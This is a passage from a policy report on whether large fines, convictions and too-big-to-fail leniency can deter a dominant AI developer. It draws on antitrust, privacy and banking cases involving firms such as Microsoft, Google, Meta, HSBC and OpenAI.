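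Large fines can also punish honest mistakes, which is unfair and weakens deterrence. Suppose Halvard has a 25% chance of a fine if it breaks the law and a 5% chance of the same fine if it obeys, because the rules are vague and regulators make errors. Obeying now reduces the risk by only 20 percentage points, so the fine needed to deter Halvard rises from $8 billion to $10 billion. A careful company would also face an expected cost of $500 million even if it obeyed the law, and might respond by withholding useful models or leaving the market.

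Heavy fines could discourage AI companies from making safety promises. SB 53 punishes a developer that fails to follow its own framework, so a higher cap on fines would give Halvard a reason to write a vaguer framework. Heavy fines for dangers the company knew about could also make it less eager to look for them. Setting minimum contents for the framework and requiring certain tests would make both responses harder, though someone would still have to check the tests.

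Economists associate an older objection to imposing the maximum for everything with Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974). If a lesser offence already carries the highest penalty, the offender faces no further penalty for committing a worse one. A kidnapper who faces death for the kidnapping has less reason to spare the victim. Article 101 sets the same 3% cap on fines for breaking a safety duty, giving the Commission misleading documents and refusing access to a model. If Halvard already expected the maximum fine for a safety breach, it might risk little by hiding the evidence, unless the Commission fined it separately for that.

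Legislators can reduce these problems without lowering the cap. The EU fines only intentional or negligent violations, which protects companies that make some honest mistakes, and the FRONTIER Act would excuse inaccurate statements in a developer's public reports on its models if they were reasonable and made in good faith. A law could also set lower fines for companies that report their own violations. Once Halvard has broken the law, it faces a 25% chance of an $8 billion fine, so it would rather confess and pay slightly under $2 billion. A company considering a violation would still expect to lose about as much as it gained, and the regulator would learn of violations that it would otherwise miss three times out of four.

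## Have large fines changed what technology firms do?

Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can count the violations that companies considered and dropped. Poncibò and Nizza note in *European and American Antitrust Fines in the Digital Market* that economists have studied at length whether penalties deter cartels but have very little evidence about abuses of dominance. Authorities seldom rule against dominant firms, and each case concerns a different practice, so researchers have few comparable decisions to pool.

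Famous cases are a biased sample because they include only companies that the threat of a fine failed to deter. Those companies' later conduct is still informative, especially where one can separate the effect of the fine from the effect of the order that usually comes with it.

The table compares fines on Microsoft, Google, Facebook (now Meta) and Apple with each company's revenue in its last full financial year.

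| Penalty | Amount | Share of annual revenue | Time from formal investigation or charges | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2004 | €497 million | 1.9% | 3½ years | Upheld in 2007 |
| Microsoft, 2006 (daily penalties) | €280.5 million | 0.8% | 7 months | Stood |
| Microsoft, 2008 | €899 million | 2.6% | 1 year | Cut to €860 million in 2012 |
| Google Shopping, 2017 | €2.42 billion | 3.0% | 6½ years | Upheld in 2024 |
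| Google Android, 2018 | €4.34 billion | 4.6% | 3 years | Cut to €4.125 billion in 2022 |
| Google AdSense, 2019 | €1.49 billion | 1.2% | Nearly 3 years | Annulled in 2024 |
| Facebook, 2019 (US) | $5 billion | 9.0% | 16 months | None, as Facebook settled |
| Apple, 2025 | €500 million | 0.15% | 13 months | Apple appealed |
| Meta, 2025 | €200 million | 0.14% | 13 months | Meta appealed |
| Google, 2026 | €890 million | 0.25% | 28 months | Open to appeal |

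### Microsoft's daily penalties

In 2004, more than five years after a rival complained, the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused the dominance of Windows. It fined the company and ordered it to give makers of rival server software the technical information they needed to make their products work with Windows, and to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft sold that version at the same price as the full one, and almost nobody bought it.

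Microsoft resisted handing over the technical information. The Commission fined it €1.5 million for each day of delay between December 2005 and June 2006, roughly 1.6% of its daily revenue. Microsoft held out for more than a year after that. In October 2007, five weeks after a court upheld the 2004 decision, it gave in and cut the patent royalty it asked for from 5.95% of a licensee's product revenue to 0.4%. The Commission later fined it again for the prices it had set before then.

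The court ruling probably influenced Microsoft more than the daily penalties did. The penalties made delay expensive, but Microsoft had put up with them for a long time. Losing in court ended its hope that the order would be overturned.

Microsoft also promised in 2009 to show European Windows users a choice of web browsers. Between May 2011 and July 2012, about 15 million of them never saw it. Microsoft blamed a technical error. The Commission had relied on the company's own reports and took more than a year to find out, although anyone who installed Windows should have been able to notice that the screen was missing. It fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013.

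### Google after 2017

The Shopping decision was about Google placing its own price-comparison service above rivals in search results. Google had 90 days to start treating rivals equally, and within that time it began letting them bid against its own service for places in the shopping box. Rivals complained for years that this brought them few visitors. The decision also helped them sue for damages. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay two price-comparison services about €572 million, nearly a quarter of the original fine.

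In the Android case, the Commission objected to contracts that required phone makers to install Google's search engine and browser to get its app store. Google changed the contracts within three months of the fine and started charging for the apps. It later offered users a choice of search engine. Rivals at first had to bid for a place on the list, but Google dropped the bidding in 2021 after complaints. In the AdSense case, Google ended the disputed advertising restrictions in 2016, soon after the Commission brought charges and almost three years before the fine.

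Google therefore changed the practices that the Commission challenged, but there is less sign that the fines deterred it from similar ones. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google again, this time under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. The offence included favouring its own services in search results, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026).

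Rao (2026), in *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search*, reported that Google had 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalties of up to 5% of its global revenue. Google replied that removing some of its richer search results, such as direct links to travel bookings, had significantly reduced bookings. Regulators praised Google's progress, and The Straits Times (2026), in *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine*, judged that the company was likely to avoid further fines. The second case may reflect a new and stricter law more than defiance, but how Google may treat its own services was still unsettled after nine years and €8 billion in fines.

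### Facebook's $5 billion settlement

In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had misled users about privacy. It paid nothing and agreed to an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. In 2018 the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million users, and the FTC later alleged that Facebook had broken the order.

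The $5 billion fine that Facebook paid in 2019 was about 23% of its profit for the previous year. Yet its shares rose by nearly 2% when newspapers first reported the figure, presumably because investors had feared a larger one. Its revenue grew by 27% in 2019.

A new 20-year order changed more inside Facebook than the fine did. The company had to review the privacy risks of new products, set up an independent privacy committee on its board and accept an outside assessor. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally. The order still let the company collect data for advertising, which was one reason two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then renamed Meta, had not fully complied with this order either, citing gaps that the assessor had found. Meta disputed this.

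### Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act

A small recurring fine may not make a large company comply quickly. The Dutch competition authority ordered Apple to let dating apps use other payment systems and fined it €5 million a week for failing to do so. Each fine was about 0.3% of Apple's average weekly profit. Tech Monitor reported in 2022 that Apple had received five of these fines in a row. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Apple "essentially prefers paying periodic fines". Apple satisfied the regulator in June 2022, after the fines had reached their €50 million limit.

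In April 2025 the Commission issued its first fines under the DMA. It fined Apple for its rules against developers telling app users about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta for making users either pay for Facebook and Instagram or accept personalised advertising. Both companies had 60 days to comply.

Apple rewrote its terms on the last day to allow links to outside offers, but it added new fees that developers criticised. Meta had introduced less personalised advertising before the fine, and in December 2025 it agreed to give users a clearer choice from January 2026.

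The fines were trivial for companies of this size, but the DMA allows further penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. At that rate, Apple would have owed about $54 million a day and passed its original fine in eleven days. This may explain why Apple acted by the deadline, even though it had let the Dutch fines accumulate for weeks.

Apple and Meta have also fought the Digital Markets Act in court. Meta won a partial victory in June 2026, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026). Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported that in July the EU's General Court rejected Apple's challenge to the decision that the act applies to its App Store and iPhone operating system. That case did not concern Apple's €500 million fine.

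In these four histories, companies mostly changed when someone told them exactly what to change, set a deadline and could make refusal expensive. Pablo Ibanez Colomo of the London School of Economics told Tech Monitor that fines alone would never make the technology giants regulate themselves and someone would have to dictate what they may do. Isabelle de Silva, who headed the French competition authority until 2021, thought fines were more than a cost of business because they help identify what was wrong. Her point seems strongest when the law is new or vague, and has little force when a company already understands a rule and finds it expensive to obey.

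### Evidence from larger samples

The best natural experiment is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Penalties were tiny before then. *EU General Data Protection Regulation Sanctions in Theory and in Practice* (Voss and Bouthinon-Dumas, 2021) reports that France's privacy authority could fine a company at most €150,000, and that an EU commissioner called one such fine on Google "pocket money". The GDPR raised the maximum for serious violations to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

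Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. In the week after it took effect, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, but the number had returned to its earlier level by the end of the year. Because websites dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones, concentration among the suppliers rose by 17% and Google gained market share.

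Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. They estimated that two years after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they would have without it.

These studies are good evidence that companies respond to a law backed by serious penalties. They can't isolate the effect of the fines, because the law also imposed paperwork, gave customers new rights and attracted wide publicity. Much of the response also came before the first large fine, €50 million against Google in January 2019. Site owners may have brought back outside suppliers because the wave of penalties they feared never came, though some may just have needed a few months to put consent forms in place.

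In a 2016 meta-analysis, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues pooled 58 studies of corporate crime in general to compare the effects of laws, punishments, regulatory measures such as inspections, and combinations of these. Punishment alone had no reliable deterrent effect. Combinations worked best, and regular inspections with some cooperation or education also looked promising. The studies covered very different offences and many had weak designs, so punishment alone may still deter some corporate crime. Few of the companies studied resembled Google, let alone an AI developer whose customers had no substitute.

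A small fine can make behaviour worse. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten nurseries in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks, recording how many parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the nurseries introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled at those nurseries and stayed high after the fine ended in week 17. The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping staff waiting, but the fine led them to see lateness as something they could buy.

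People often apply the nursery experiment's result to corporations, but it only partly fits. A company's finance department already treats many obligations as prices, so a fine removes less guilt there. Individual employees may be more like the parents. An engineer who argues for another month of safety tests has a weaker case if her manager can say that skipping them costs $1 million and the company has budgeted for it. But most government fines come with a public finding of wrongdoing and an order to stop, unlike the nurseries' fine. The experiment also has no bearing on large fines, since parents facing a $300 charge would presumably have come on time.

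### How fines get stuck

Companies may not pay a fine until years after regulators announce it, if they pay at all. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the privacy authority of the country where it has its main establishment. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority became the lead regulator for much of the industry. Voss and Bouthinon-Dumas wrote in 2021 that the authority had so far failed to act against the American giants.

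Ireland has since announced some of the largest privacy fines in the world. But noyb, an Austrian privacy group, said in 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on major companies, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Billions of euros were still under appeal, so companies may yet have to pay, but they can use the money in the meantime. Other authorities have also pushed Ireland to be stricter. In 2021, several of them objected to its draft decision on WhatsApp, and the EU's data-protection board made Ireland raise the fine, which ended up at €225 million.

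Some data protection authorities rarely issue fines. PPC Land reports that Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines, totaling €47,000. Across the EU and its close partners, only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. If a company faced that chance of being fined, the fine would have to be 77 times what it gained from the violation to deter it. A famous company that commits a serious violation must face a higher chance, since many complaints are minor or mistaken.

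Courts can also cancel a fine without clearing the company. In 2021 Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million over targeted advertising. A tribunal upheld the fine in March 2025, but a higher court annulled it a year later. Although the higher court agreed that Amazon had broken the law, it found that the regulator had not established whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, as Digital Watch's *Luxembourg court overturns major GDPR fine against Amazon* explains.

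The AI Act avoids the Irish bottleneck because the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But the Commission faces the same problem as the regulator in the Amazon case, because it has to show intent or negligence and the developer will hold much of the evidence.

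### American pressure on EU fines

Most of the companies facing the largest EU fines are American, and the US government has taken their side. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries that imposed digital taxes or fines on American companies. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology that September, he threatened a trade investigation. In December the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for giving researchers too little access to data. The United States then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws, from entering the country.

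*The EU's Fine Regime Is a Costly Policy Problem* objects to capping fines based on worldwide turnover, which weighs most heavily on firms that earn most of their money outside Europe. Its publisher, ITIF, is a Washington think tank with technology companies among its donors. The paper's main example is Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The fine was 1.1% of Meta's global revenue, but ITIF puts it at 5.3% of its EU revenue. ITIF adds that the violation stemmed from a conflict between European privacy law and American surveillance law, and that the Irish authority had opposed a fine. It wants the US government to use trade negotiations to end fines based on global turnover.

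Gaveas (2026) reported in *Κομισιόν*, after the Google fine in July, that the EU says its digital law is not up for negotiation. The Commission announced the fine while Washington was preparing new tariffs, so the tariff threats did not prevent it.

ITIF is right that worldwide turnover can exaggerate what a company gained in Europe. Its claim that Chinese firms attract far less attention is harder to accept, because nearly half of the €1.15 billion in GDPR fines that PPC Land reports for 2025 came from one Irish decision against the Chinese-owned TikTok. A law aimed at the largest platforms will also apply mostly to American companies while most of them are American.

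It is unclear whether the pressure has made fines smaller. The DMA fines of 2025 and 2026 were all below 0.3% of revenue, while Google's fines for Shopping and Android were 3% or more. The Commission may have set lower fines because it was wary of a trade war, or because the DMA had applied for only a short time when the violations occurred. It said it had taken their duration into account.

Foreign support of this kind could matter more to a dominant AI developer than its lawyers. If the US government regarded Halvard's model as the country's main advantage over China, the Commission would have to weigh the benefit of fining Halvard against the harm that US tariffs might do to European carmakers, who had nothing to do with the violation. Britain faces a similar choice. Its online-safety regulator began investigating X over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI,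 and Nolan (2026), in *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes*, described the risk of a clash with the United States over free speech.

### Penalties on AI developers so far

Governments have rarely penalized AI developers over their models. The table lists the known fines on developers of chatbots. It leaves out Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that Italy, France and Greece each fined €20 million in 2022 over its database of faces.

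| Developer | Authority | Fine | Main reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter Lab | South Korea, 2021 | 103 million won (about $93,000) | Training a chatbot on private messages | No known appeal |
| OpenAI | South Korea, 2023 | 3.6 million won (about $2,800) | Late report of a data leak | No known appeal |
| Google | France, 2024 | €250 million | Broken promises to news publishers, including using their work to train its chatbot without telling them | Google settled |
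| OpenAI | Italy, 2024 | €15 million | Training on personal data without a legal basis, and other privacy violations | Court annulled the fine in 2026 |
| Luka | Italy, 2025 | €5 million | Privacy violations and no age checks on its chatbot Replika | Luka appealed; no known ruling |
| Character Technologies | Italy, 2026 | €158,000 | Weak age checks and safeguards for minors on Character.AI | No known ruling |

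Excluding the French fine, which also covered conduct unrelated to AI, the penalties that have not been annulled total about €5.2 million. OpenAI took in that much roughly every four hours in 2025. None of the six penalties concerned catastrophic risk, so they barely test whether fines can make a developer careful about dangerous models.

OpenAI escaped an Italian fine without having to show that it had obeyed the law. According to PPC Land's account of the judgment, a leak in March 2023 let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act against it. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary four days after the leak, and Ireland became its lead regulator in February 2024. Italy continued its case and fined OpenAI that November. In March 2026 a Rome court held that the case should have moved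 to Dublin, without examining whether OpenAI had violated anyone's privacy. The court did not find that OpenAI had set up the subsidiary to escape the case.

The Italian authority had changed OpenAI's conduct much earlier, and without a fine. In March 2023 it temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. Within weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, let users keep their data out of training and introduced age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Irish regulator got similar results in 2024. X agreed to stop training Grok on Europeans' public posts after the regulator took it to court, and Meta paused training on Europeans' posts for nearly a year and resumed with better safeguards. All three companies had competitors at the time, and a ban that deprived them of European users or data could help those competitors.

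A ban does not guarantee lasting compliance either. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked Replika in February 2023, partly because it lacked age checks. More than two years later, when the Garante announced a fine on Replika's developer, Luka, it said the age checks Luka had since introduced were still deficient (Garante, *AI*).

Private lawsuits have cost AI developers far more than regulators have. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books, about a hundred times Italy's fine on OpenAI. US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and the case covered nearly 500,000 works, so Anthropic risked a judgment of up to about $75 billion. Damages that grow with the number of victims avoid the weakness of a flat cap. But they depend on victims who can sue, and people who are only exposed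 to a risk from a secret model will usually not know about it.

Larger government penalties may follow. The Commission has been investigating X over Grok since January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on harmful online content (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). In August, the Commission placed ChatGPT in that law's strictest tier, which applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Straits Times reported in *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) that OpenAI had four months to comply, so its deadline is the end of December.

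## Does being too big to fail protect a company from punishment?

People call a company too big to fail when they expect a government to save it for fear of the damage a collapse would do. The government might rescue the company from bankruptcy by lending it money, guaranteeing its debts or buying its shares. The phrase also covers leniency. Prosecutors and regulators sometimes choose a milder penalty because they fear what a harsher one would do to everyone else.

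The prospect of a rescue gives officials a reason to be lenient. If taxpayers would have to save Halvard, a penalty that might bankrupt it could also cost them money. Suppose its collapse would cost the public $1 trillion, and prosecutors think an $8 billion fine has a 1% chance of causing it. The expected cost to the public is $10 billion, which is more than the fine would bring in. Prosecutors might therefore settle for less, even though they think a collapse is very unlikely. Halvard would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the risk, and it knows its own finances better than prosecutors do.

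A company can also get leniency because its customers would have nowhere else to go, even if nobody would rescue it. For a dominant developer, this probably matters more than the prospect of a rescue. A company without close rivals can charge high prices, so it is less likely to need a rescue than a company that has borrowed heavily to keep up.

### Arthur Andersen and KPMG

American prosecutors are cautious about convicting big companies, in large part because of what happened to Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud, and Andersen's staff destroyed documents about Enron. Brickey (2003) recounts in *Andersen's Fall from Grace* that prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice after plea negotiations broke down. A jury convicted it in June 2002. By August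 it had closed in the United States, according to the Cato Institute's *Has Pendulum Swung Too Far*, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work.

Andersen's sentence was only a $500,000 fine and probation. The conviction was fatal because it left the firm unable to audit public companies, which *Indicting Corporations Revisited* says "amounted to death" for an accounting firm. Andersen might have failed anyway, since many clients had left before the verdict and Enron's investors were suing. In 2005, after the firm's business was gone, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because of faulty jury instructions.

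According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, companies' defense lawyers repeatedly told the story as proof that the government should rarely charge a company, and prosecutors moved away from convictions as a result. The usual alternative is a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but drop it after a few years if the company pays a penalty, reforms itself and stays out of trouble.

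KPMG, another of the five firms, got such an agreement in 2005. It admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters that had helped rich clients evade at least $2.5 billion in tax, paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor. Alberto Gonzales, then the attorney general, said that convicting an organisation could harm innocent workers and even the national economy. Nobody expected the government to bail out KPMG, but Andersen's collapse had left only four large firms. That made each of them harder to punish, because big companies would have struggled to find auditors if another had gone.

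### HSBC's settlement

In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted breaking American laws on money laundering and sanctions. At least $881 million from drug trafficking had passed through its US subsidiary, and other parts of the bank had helped customers in countries such as Iran hide their identity from American banks. HSBC paid about $1.92 billion, which one analyst estimated was five weeks' income, and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors charged none of its executives or employees.

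*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, reconstructs how this happened. It concerns a Democratic administration, and the committee did not formally adopt it, but it is based on internal Treasury emails, which it reprints. By September 2012 the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended seeking a guilty plea. A plea would have required the US bank regulator to consider whether to hold a hearing on revoking the bank's American charter. British regulators warned that even the threat of this could cause a global financial disaster. George Osborne, the British finance minister, sent a similar warning to the head of the Federal Reserve. In November Attorney General Eric Holder offered the bank a deferred prosecution agreement instead.

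Nobody seems to have had a good estimate of what a criminal case against the bank would do to the financial system. The Justice Department asked the Treasury, but a Treasury official later testified that the Treasury had been unable to offer any meaningful assessment. Much of the alarm came from the bank's home government, which had an obvious interest in protecting it.

HSBC also kept some bargaining power after the decision to spare it. Holder's offer was supposed to be final, with a deadline of 14 November, but the bank negotiated for almost another month. Under the first draft, executives who failed a compliance review would lose their whole bonus for the year. The final version covered only senior executives, who "could" lose theirs.

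In March 2013 Holder told senators that some financial institutions had become so large that it was "difficult for us to prosecute them", because charging them might damage the national or even the world economy. After an outcry, he told a House committee in May that his words had been misconstrued and that "banks are not too big to jail", but the emails fit his first statement better.

Even if the fear for the bank was justified, it was a poor reason to spare the people who ran it. *Too big to fail, too big to jail*, an academic study of the case, points out that the risk to the financial system attaches to institutions, not individuals. Prosecutors might have lacked evidence against particular managers, but charging one would not have endangered the bank's charter.

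### Do convictions destroy companies?

Brandon Garrett, an American law professor, studied more than 250 agreements from 2001 to 2012 in which prosecutors deferred or declined to bring charges against companies. In his 2014 book *Too Big to Jail*, he reported that nearly half of the companies paid no criminal fine, though many compensated victims or paid other penalties. Prosecutors charged no individuals in about two-thirds of the cases.

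Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, used Garrett's database of convicted companies to find out what happened to them. He found no publicly traded company that failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Many of the plea agreements also required the internal reforms that prosecutors give as a reason for deferring charges. He concluded that prosecutors should convict more companies and save deferred prosecution for extraordinary cases.

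His finding is weaker than it sounds. Andersen was a partnership, so it was not in his sample. Prosecutors may also have spared the companies most likely to collapse if convicted. The result shows that many companies can survive a conviction, but HSBC's defenders could still have argued that a giant bank was different.

Later cases undercut that argument. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014, and five more large banks did so in 2015. Regulators had signalled beforehand that the banks would keep their licences, and none collapsed because of its plea. At Andersen and HSBC, much of the feared damage depended on how the government's own regulators would respond to a conviction, so officials could have reduced it by coordinating first.

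Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies about 16 million Californians, is a closer match for a dominant developer because most of its customers have no other grid to use. A jury convicted it in 2016 over a gas explosion that killed eight people. It was still on probation when it caused a wildfire in 2018, and it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the fire. It was bankrupt when it entered the plea but kept supplying electricity.

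| Company | Outcome | Payment | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Andersen, 2002 | Convicted | $500,000 | Closed within months |
| KPMG, 2005 | Charge deferred | $456 million | Prosecutors dropped the charge in 2007 |
| HSBC, 2012 | Charges deferred | $1.92 billion | Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2017 |
| Credit Suisse, 2014 | Pleaded guilty | $2.6 billion | Failed in 2023 after other scandals and losses |
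| BNP Paribas, 2014 | Pleaded guilty | $8.9 billion | Lost some dollar-clearing business for a year |
| PG&E, 2020 | Pleaded guilty | About $3.5 million | Left bankruptcy two weeks later |

PG&E was convicted despite having no competitors, but its position limited how severely it could be punished. California could hardly take away the licence of a company that supplied so many homes, and the criminal fine was tiny compared with the $13.5 billion that PG&E agreed to pay wildfire victims.

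An AI developer should be better able to survive a conviction than Andersen was. No US law requires it to have a licence to build or sell a model. Agencies could bar it from federal contracts, which would hurt, but hospitals and companies could remain its customers.

A very large fine could be more dangerous to a company than a conviction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt most AI startups, and that Anthropic is the most likely exception because it might be able to raise more money. The estimate is based on a value of about $60 billion for Anthropic, which is long out of date. A court could let a company pay in instalments. The law professor John Coffee suggested in 1981 that companies pay fines in newly issued shares, which would reduce existing shareholders' stake in the company without taking any of its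 cash.

### OpenAI and the federal backstop

AI's best-known too-big-to-fail episode began on 5 November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" (Tangermann, *No Bailouts*). OpenAI had promised to spend $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, more than a hundred times its 2025 revenue, according to *Has OpenAI become too big to fail?* in the newsletter cafetechinenglish. With a federal guarantee, lenders would have risked little, so OpenAI could have borrowed far more at lower interest rates.

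Friar soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that unnamed officials said the idea was not under consideration. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* quotes him as adding that "if we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail".

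OpenAI had not ruled out all public help. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* noted that the company had already proposed extending manufacturing incentives to AI data centres. In a letter described in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested that OpenAI might be entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have no choice but to save it.

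Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, saw no parallel between banks and technology companies, which fail all the time. A good reason to treat them differently is that banks hold deposits and AI developers don't. Depositors can demand their money at any moment, so one bank's failure can start a run on others within hours.

Sacks's reason for refusing a bailout would not apply to a dominant developer. He said that the United States had at least five major companies building frontier models and that "if one fails, others will take its place." That was true in 2025 and still is. But if Halvard were two years ahead, an official who refused a bailout for the same reason would have to accept that customers could do much less with the replacements.

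### Leicht's argument

The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI had much to gain from seeming too big to fail, even if it never received a bailout. He compared OpenAI to the British East India Company, which Britain rescued in the 1770s because the empire would have lost trade and administrative power, as well as money, if the company had collapsed.

Leicht thinks that seeming indispensable helps OpenAI with politicians. AI developers need favourable treatment on matters such as building permits, electricity and copyright, and public opinion makes that support harder to keep. A politician who fears a stock-market crash, or a bill for the company's debts, will hesitate to withdraw it.

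The impression also reassures business partners and investors. Suppose lenders think Halvard has a 5% chance of defaulting each year, and that a default would lose them 60% of their money. They will want about 3% a year in extra interest (5% × 60%). If they believe the government would cover their losses half the time, they need only 1.5%. On $100 billion of debt, Halvard saves $1.5 billion a year without the government having promised or paid anything.

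Leicht traced the impression to three sources. First, AI shares were driving a stock-market rally that the president was proud of. Second, OpenAI had signed deals with many companies and foreign governments, which would be hurt if it failed and might lobby on its behalf. Third, AI was becoming valuable to the economy and to national strategy, and OpenAI had made itself almost synonymous with AI. He thought the third point was partly fair, because he believes American companies should stay at the frontier. AI's importance does not by itself make OpenAI essential, but he doubted that the rest of the industry could easily survive OpenAI's collapse.

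He still thought a bailout unlikely, because governments rescue companies for their political importance rather than their market value. The carmakers saved in 2008 and 2009 employed many voters in Michigan, and Lockheed, saved in 1971, was critical to military production. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in California, which is rarely contested in elections. Its strategic value would also be easiest to doubt when it needed help, because a company that has missed its revenue forecasts is poor evidence that AI is vital.

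Leicht's next reason was that others could reuse much of what the industry had bought. Many of the planned data centres had not been built yet, and the finished ones and the engineers could be put to other work. A car factory is much harder to convert. Leicht's last reason was that AI companies were unpopular, so a bailout would help the politicians who opposed it.

He thought Friar had hurt OpenAI by mentioning a backstop openly, because the idea worked best while it was only implied. He worried more that companies seeking special treatment would discredit public support for AI in general.

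Leicht was writing about subsidies and loans, but his argument also applies to punishment. An official who would never approve a bailout may still avoid imposing a fine that could set off a crash. Ruling out a rescue could even strengthen the case for leniency, because nobody would be ready to limit the damage.

### AI debt in 2026

AI companies have since become much more entangled with the financial system. In its July *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England calculated that these companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, compared with a quarter in 2022. The November edition (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for instance, a chipmaker invests in a developer that then buys its chips. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer.

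The hyperscalers owe most of the debt. These are the five companies with the largest AI data centres (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). The Bank expected them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It put their total debts and commitments at more than $4 trillion. That sum includes leases, guarantees and promised purchases as well as money already borrowed, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

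OpenAI's failure could affect the five, though it is not one of them. Daleep Singh, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Axios that other companies were buying chips partly because they feared being left behind, and that this demand would vanish if OpenAI stumbled. Chips also serve as collateral for billions of dollars of loans, so a fall in their price would hurt lenders. Singh still did not consider OpenAI too big to fail, because he did not expect the government to intervene.

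The Bank of England's tests suggest that the damage would be serious but bearable, at least in Britain. In July its staff modelled a collapse of confidence in AI that cut American share prices by 45% over six quarters. British output fell by 2.2 percentage points in this scenario, but the strain was no worse than in earlier tests that British banks had passed. In November there was a smaller, real shock when companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange lost more than $4 trillion of value in a week. Prices partly recovered, and the Bank saw little effect on other markets. But American savers and lenders are more exposed than British ones, and the Bank expects AI companies to need even more financing in 2027.

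New evidence weakens Leicht's point about reusable assets. The Bank of England warned that the most advanced data centres can quickly become outdated if they cannot support the latest chips, and that the chips have short and uncertain lives. A buyer in a crash might pay very little for either. But demand for older chips was strong in July.

His point about politics still looks right. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) told Democrats that they could build a lasting majority by refusing a bailout. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urged governments to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue. On 20 November, campaigners repeated the call in the Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). All of them are critics of the industry, so their statements are better evidence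 of the opposition a bailout would meet than of how a frightened Congress would vote.

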